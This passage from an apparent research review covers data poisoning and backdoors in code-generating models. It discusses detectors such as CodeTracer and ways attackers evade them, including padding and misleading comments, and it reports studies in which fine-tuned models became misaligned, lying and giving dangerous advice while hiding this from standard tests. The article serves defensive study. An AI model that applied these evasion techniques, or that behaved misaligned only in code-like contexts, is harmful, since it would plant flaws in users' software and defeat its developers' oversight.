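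The reported false-positive rate is close to zero mainly because there were so many clean files. CodeTracer wrongly flagged 25 to 72 of them in each test. For every attack except TrojanPuzzle, that was more than the 20 poisoned files, so most of the flagged files were clean. GPT-4.1 read only the 500 closest matches and wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 15% of the clean files among them.

Help Net Security also argues that the three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar examples. The clean files probably did include examples of disabled certificate validation. Judging by the file counts in the 2024 CodeBreaker study, about 87 of the 80,000 clean files would have this flaw, and CodeTracer flagged 25 to 72 clean files in the certificate-validation tests. The same counts suggest that only about two clean files had the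 unsafe Flask call, yet CodeTracer flagged 26 to 52, so most of those files must have contained something else that GPT-4.1 classified as equivalent. Gao and colleagues don't report separate results for clean files with the same flaw.

Removing an honest programmer's vulnerable file may still improve the model, since the file could have contributed to the bad suggestion. But CodeTracer's list doesn't prove an attack, because CodeTracer assumes that a backdoor caused the suggestion.

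Gao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how CodeTracer works. Padding the poisoned functions with unrelated code raised the share of missed files to 5%, and adding comments meant to mislead GPT-4.1 left it at 2%. An attacker might get more files past CodeTracer by planting over 500, because a single search with the default setting can't return them all. Someone could also submit a false report to get harmless files removed, so the researchers recommend that a person review reports first.

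### The defences compared

| Defence | When it acts | Access needed | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering and spectral signatures | Before the final training | Training data and a model trained on it | Poison that stands out clearly inside the model | Most poisoned code in tests |
| KillBadCode | Before training | Training data and a few clean snippets | Inserted triggers that look out of place | Probably natural-looking triggers and poisoning without a trigger |
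| CodeScan | After training | Ability to send prompts | Recurring payloads with a flaw the defender named | Flaws not on the list and some payloads that depend on other code |
| Microsoft's scanner | After training | Model weights | Fixed triggers that the model has memorised | Variable or context-dependent triggers |
| Static analysis and language-model review | When code appears | The suggested code | Known flaws, including some disguised ones | New disguises and flaws without a rule |
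| Sandboxes and network limits | When code runs | Control of the computer and network | Harm to other files and contact with unapproved addresses | Flaws that stay in the finished product |
| CodeTracer | After a reported bad suggestion | Fine-tuning data, prompt and answer | Files with the same unsafe behaviour | Suggestions nobody reports, and the difference between an attack and a mistake |

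## Why code attracts poisoning, and what limits the attack

Planted code does harm only if several conditions hold. A model's developer has to collect the planted files and keep enough of them after filtering, and the model has to learn the payload and retain it through later training. Someone then has to use the model in the right context, and the model has to produce the payload. The user or agent has to accept the payload, which has to end up in software or on a computer that the attacker can exploit.

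### Multiplying through the chain

The next table gives each condition an invented probability to show how the chain works, not to estimate the real risk. One column describes a completion tool that suggests an unsafe template call to a developer whose code a colleague reviews. The other describes an agent with no reviewer, whose payload is a command that downloads and runs a script. Each probability assumes that all the conditions above it hold, so multiplying the probabilities in a column gives the chance of the whole chain.

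| Condition | Completion tool with a human reviewer | Agent without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer collects the poison | 50% | 50% |
| Enough of it survives filtering | 20% | 20% |
| The finished model has learned the payload | 10% | 10% |
| A user's request has the right context | 1% | 1% |
| The model produces the payload | 5% | 5% |
| The people or the agent accept it | 25% | 90% |
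| The attacker can exploit the result | 2% | 50% |
| All seven | 1 in 40 million | About 1 in 440,000 |

The 25% is based on the assumptions that the developer keeps half of the payloads and that the reviewer misses half of those. Half is fewer than most people kept with the poisoned generator in Oh and colleagues' study. The 2% allows for programs that never go online or that the attacker never finds. A command runs on the user's own computer, so the only assumption in the agent column is that isolation or network limits stop it half the time.

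These results apply to a single request, but the first three conditions have to hold only once for each model. There is a 1% chance that all three hold and the model is poisoned. If users send a poisoned model a million requests, the attacker can expect 2.5 exploitable programs from the completion tool or 225 compromised computers from the agent. Allowing for the 99% chance that the model is not poisoned, the chance of at least one victim is about 0.9% for the completion tool and 1% for the agent.

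With that many requests, whether the attacker gets any victim depends almost entirely on the conditions before release, and the number of victims depends on the later ones. With only 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one victim would be about 0.025% for the completion tool and 0.9% for the agent.

A change that makes a poisoning attack more likely to succeed at one step may make it less likely to succeed at another. TrojanPuzzle, for instance, gets past more filters than the open attack but succeeds less often.

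### Small differences in code that runs

Insecure or malicious code does its harm by running, whether or not anyone has understood it, and an agent may run it before anyone has read it. A false statement in a chatbot's answer, by contrast, does harm only if a reader believes it and acts on it.

The difference between safe and unsafe code can also be tiny. Yan and colleagues point out that the safe and unsafe Flask calls are both valid code that suits the context. *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that prevents SQL injection by deleting quotation marks, semicolons and hyphens from a visitor's input. The protection fails if the list of characters to delete contains a colon instead of the semicolon. It also fails if the list contains a wide version of the semicolon, which looks almost identical. A program can easily flag the wide semicolon, but a colon is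 normal in code, so a reader has to know what the function is for to see that it is wrong.

Ryu and colleagues also argue that developers need to know more about security when they use code assistants. A programmer writing code can avoid many flaws by following a few safe practices, such as using a library's own function to clean input, without understanding the attacks they prevent. But someone checking an assistant's code has to recognise every kind of flaw it might contain. Ryu and colleagues add that human mistakes tend to occur in certain error-prone situations, whereas an attacker can put a flaw anywhere. That difference matters less for poisoning, because many payloads in the experiments were mistakes programmers already make.

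Code also contains names that identify its owner, such as in-house libraries and file paths, and these can limit a backdoor to one company, as Schuster and colleagues and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* showed. But a few models serve a large share of all programmers, so one successful attack could also reach people who have no software or employer in common. Ryu and colleagues cite Stack Overflow surveys in which over 80% of developers used ChatGPT for coding tasks in both 2024 and 2025. Having so many programmers on a few models helps defenders too, because the companies behind the most popular models can afford careful filtering, and replacing one model protects all its users.

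### Buying popularity on GitHub

Some model developers select training repositories by popularity, which attackers can fake by buying GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measured how common fake stars had become.

Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. To find these purchased stars, the researchers built a program called StarScout and ran it on public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for accounts that star one repository and then do almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. A group had to include at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository had to get at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days.

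StarScout flagged six million stars as suspected fakes. Some belonged to popular projects that had probably not bought any, because fake accounts also star well-known repositories to look genuine. The researchers therefore kept only repositories that had more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, if those stars made up over half of the month's total and over 10% of the repository's total. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars. Fake-star campaigns surged in 2024, and in July they involved about one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars.

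Outsiders can't prove that a particular star is fake, but about 90% of these repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Many of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think most of the deleted repositories were traps containing malware. They found no sign of an attempt to influence a model, but they did not look for one.

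Fake stars attracted little lasting attention from people. Only 78 of the repositories appeared in the available records of GitHub's Trending page, and only 229 had packages in a public registry. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars a month later, compared with 0.36% for a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association with fake stars became slightly negative.

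However, an attacker who wants to get into a training set doesn't need lasting popularity. The repository only has to be online when a crawler visits and have enough stars when someone selects the data. Many of the campaigns found by StarScout would have failed to meet even these conditions, since 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days. StarCoder2's training data drew on the whole archive, so a repository didn't need stars to get in, though they could help a file survive de-duplication. Buying stars mainly helps when a model's developers collect only popular projects.

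### When models learn from model-written code

AI companies now use their own models for much of their programming. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Google stated in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and the companies may count differently. The figures also don't show how much public code comes from models, since outside crawlers can't collect a company's private code.

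Developers also publish model-written code, and later models are trained on it. A poisoned model could therefore pass its payload on to other models without further work by the attacker. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models write half of all new Flask code, that a poisoned model writes a fifth of that half, and that it uses the unsafe call 5% of the time. The call would appear in an additional 0.5% of new Flask code. In the data behind the CodeBreaker study, 10 of 4,124 relevant files (0.24%) contained the call, so the addition would roughly triple its share.

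But 0.5% is only a tenth of the poisoned model's own rate. If the next model simply matched the rate in its training data, it would suggest the call much less often, and the payload would become rarer with each generation. A backdoor might last longer because the payload appears beside its trigger. If the trigger is a formatting style, for example, the published code contains the same pairing that the attacker planted, and code in other styles doesn't dilute it.

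The companies' internal code matters because some of it trains and tests the next models. At Anthropic, agents working on this code might encounter the kind of file path that triggered the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. An attacker who got a command to run there might reach the next model's training data or weights. This is speculation, as there appears to be no published test, and outsiders can't judge how well the companies' isolation and review would prevent such an attack.

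### Emergent misalignment

Insecure training code can also affect a model's behaviour outside programming. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with Python code containing vulnerabilities that the user had neither requested nor been warned about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment, and CrowdStrike later suggested it as a possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

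The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when users had asked for insecure code for use in teaching, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it in those tests.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. The researchers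 suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad code strengthens its imitation of characters who would write such code.

This might make poisoning easier to notice. An attacker wants the model to seem normal apart from the payload, but users would quickly report a code assistant that praised Nazis. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a version of OpenAI's o3-mini for writing insecure code, and the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

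However, these models were trained on far more insecure code than an outsider is likely to plant. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, mild misalignment appeared with 75% insecure code. The suspicious feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed the misalignment test, so monitoring the feature could give a developer an earlier warning. But even 5% is 25 times the poison rate in Aghakhani and colleagues' main experiment.

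The visible signs of misalignment can also disappear while the model keeps writing insecure code. Retraining GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code removed almost all the misalignment, and the same amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. After the full retraining, though, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who saw the hostile answers stop might wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

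A later study, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), found that mixing in harmless data can hide the misalignment instead of removing it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on different mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to programming, with or without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The next table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

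| Insecure code in the training data | Instruction to use a Python string | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained under this instruction even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples. The model then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the instruction was present, about ten times the rate without it. The harmless chat removed most of the misalignment, but a standard test would have made the removal look nearly complete.

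They also retested the case in which users ask for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 still seemed normal on the standard questions, but when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

These findings give developers less reason to expect that they would notice poisoning. The misalignment remained in contexts that resembled code, which is where people use a code assistant, but ordinary safety questions did not reveal it. Developers could add code-like prompts to their safety tests, but this would help only if the poison caused some misalignment. None of these experiments shows whether a few hundred insecure files in a large dataset would cause any.

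The training examples are also hard to filter. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares them to clean-label poisoning, in which each planted example looks ordinary on its own. No attacker wrote these examples, and they contain no openly harmful text, but they changed the model's behaviour as an attack would. Two recent filters for language models, GraCeFul and GradSentry, look for a trigger paired with a fixed response, but emergent misalignment in its standard form has no trigger or fixed response.

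### Reasons to choose another attack

Poisoning has serious drawbacks for an attacker. Programmers can run, test and scan code, which they can't do with a false claim in prose. They can also rescan old projects when someone writes a new scanning rule, so discovering one planted flaw could lead to repairs in many programs. But tests and scanners miss many planted flaws, and Ryu and colleagues add that a scanner's warning helps only if someone understands it well enough to fix the problem. A developer who depends on an assistant might ask the same poisoned model for the repair, although asking an unrelated model would be safer.

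Model developers also filter their data and increasingly train on examples that other models have written, which reduces the share that strangers control. This synthetic data makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because poison can enter through the model or documents used to produce it. A poisoned model can write poisoned examples, and Boisvert and colleagues showed that hidden text in a web page can get into recordings of an agent at work.

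The long delay and uncertain result are harder to overcome. With the invented numbers in the chain above, 99 campaigns in 100 would not produce a poisoned model, and the attacker wouldn't know whether a campaign had worked until the model's release. The attacker could then test the model by typing the trigger, but a failed test wouldn't show which condition had failed. Publishing files takes little effort, so the attacker could run many campaigns to improve the odds, but this would also give defenders more suspicious files to find.

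Finally, an attacker who wants vulnerable programs may be able to find them without poisoning a model. Ryu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in January 2025 and found that ordinary requests could produce code with improper input validation, unrestricted file uploads or wrong file permissions. Poisoning is more useful for a payload that clean models almost never produce, such as the unsafe Flask call or a command that contacts the attacker's server. Poisoning would also let the attacker know in advance which flaw to look for, and a backdoor could confine that flaw to one company.

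### Attacks at the time of use

Ryu and colleagues argue that attacks on the developer's account or browser are a more realistic threat than poisoning. In one of the two attacks they tested, the attacker uses a stolen password to change ChatGPT's Custom Instructions, a setting whose text ChatGPT adds to each of the user's requests. As of June 2025, ChatGPT did not alert users when someone changed this setting, even from another continent.

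The other attack uses a malicious browser extension. The user sees ChatGPT's normal answer, but when they press the copy button, the extension puts a vulnerable version on the clipboard. A separate model on the attacker's server writes this version while ChatGPT is answering.

Ryu and colleagues tested these attacks on 13 types of flaw. The attacks sometimes failed. ChatGPT didn't follow a direct instruction to write code open to SQL injection, for example, but it did use a supposedly protective function that didn't work. In a study with 21 participants, mostly graduate students with security training, seven of the eight people with altered instructions submitted both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 people with the extension. Only two participants reported anything unusual, and neither recognised the attack. No group used an unaltered ChatGPT, so the study can't show how many of these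 flaws would have appeared anyway.

The researchers argue against poisoning as a method of attack because it requires some control over the training data, developers can clean this data, and the attacker can't change the payload once the model has learned it. Criminals already trade stolen passwords and distribute malicious extensions, and either would let them switch to a different flaw at any time. Ryu and colleagues don't compare costs, but a stolen password is probably cheaper than planting thousands of documents that may never reach a model.

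| | Poisoned training data | Altered account or browser |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Files that reach the training data | The victim's password or an installed extension |
| When it starts working | After the developer trains and releases the model | Almost immediately |
| Whom it can reach | Potentially every user of the model | Only people whose account or browser the attacker controls |
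| Whether the attacker can change the payload | Not a learned flaw, but possibly a script that a learned command downloads | Yes, at any time |
| How the victim can end it | By using a different model | By securing the account and resetting the instructions, or by removing the extension |

The objection that the payload is fixed therefore applies more to insecure code than to a command like the one in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

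But other attacks can reach many people too. Ryu and colleagues cite one in which criminals altered legitimate browser extensions with at least 3.2 million users. Someone who controls a victim's browser may also be able to steal data immediately, without waiting for a vulnerable program to go online.

The main advantage of poisoning is that the attacker never needs access to the victim's accounts or computers. A company can protect its passwords and ban unapproved extensions, but it usually can't inspect the data used to train the model its programmers use. But most criminals who want money would probably do better with stolen accounts, malicious packages or altered extensions. Poisoning makes more sense for a patient attacker whose target is well protected against those methods but relies on a popular model.
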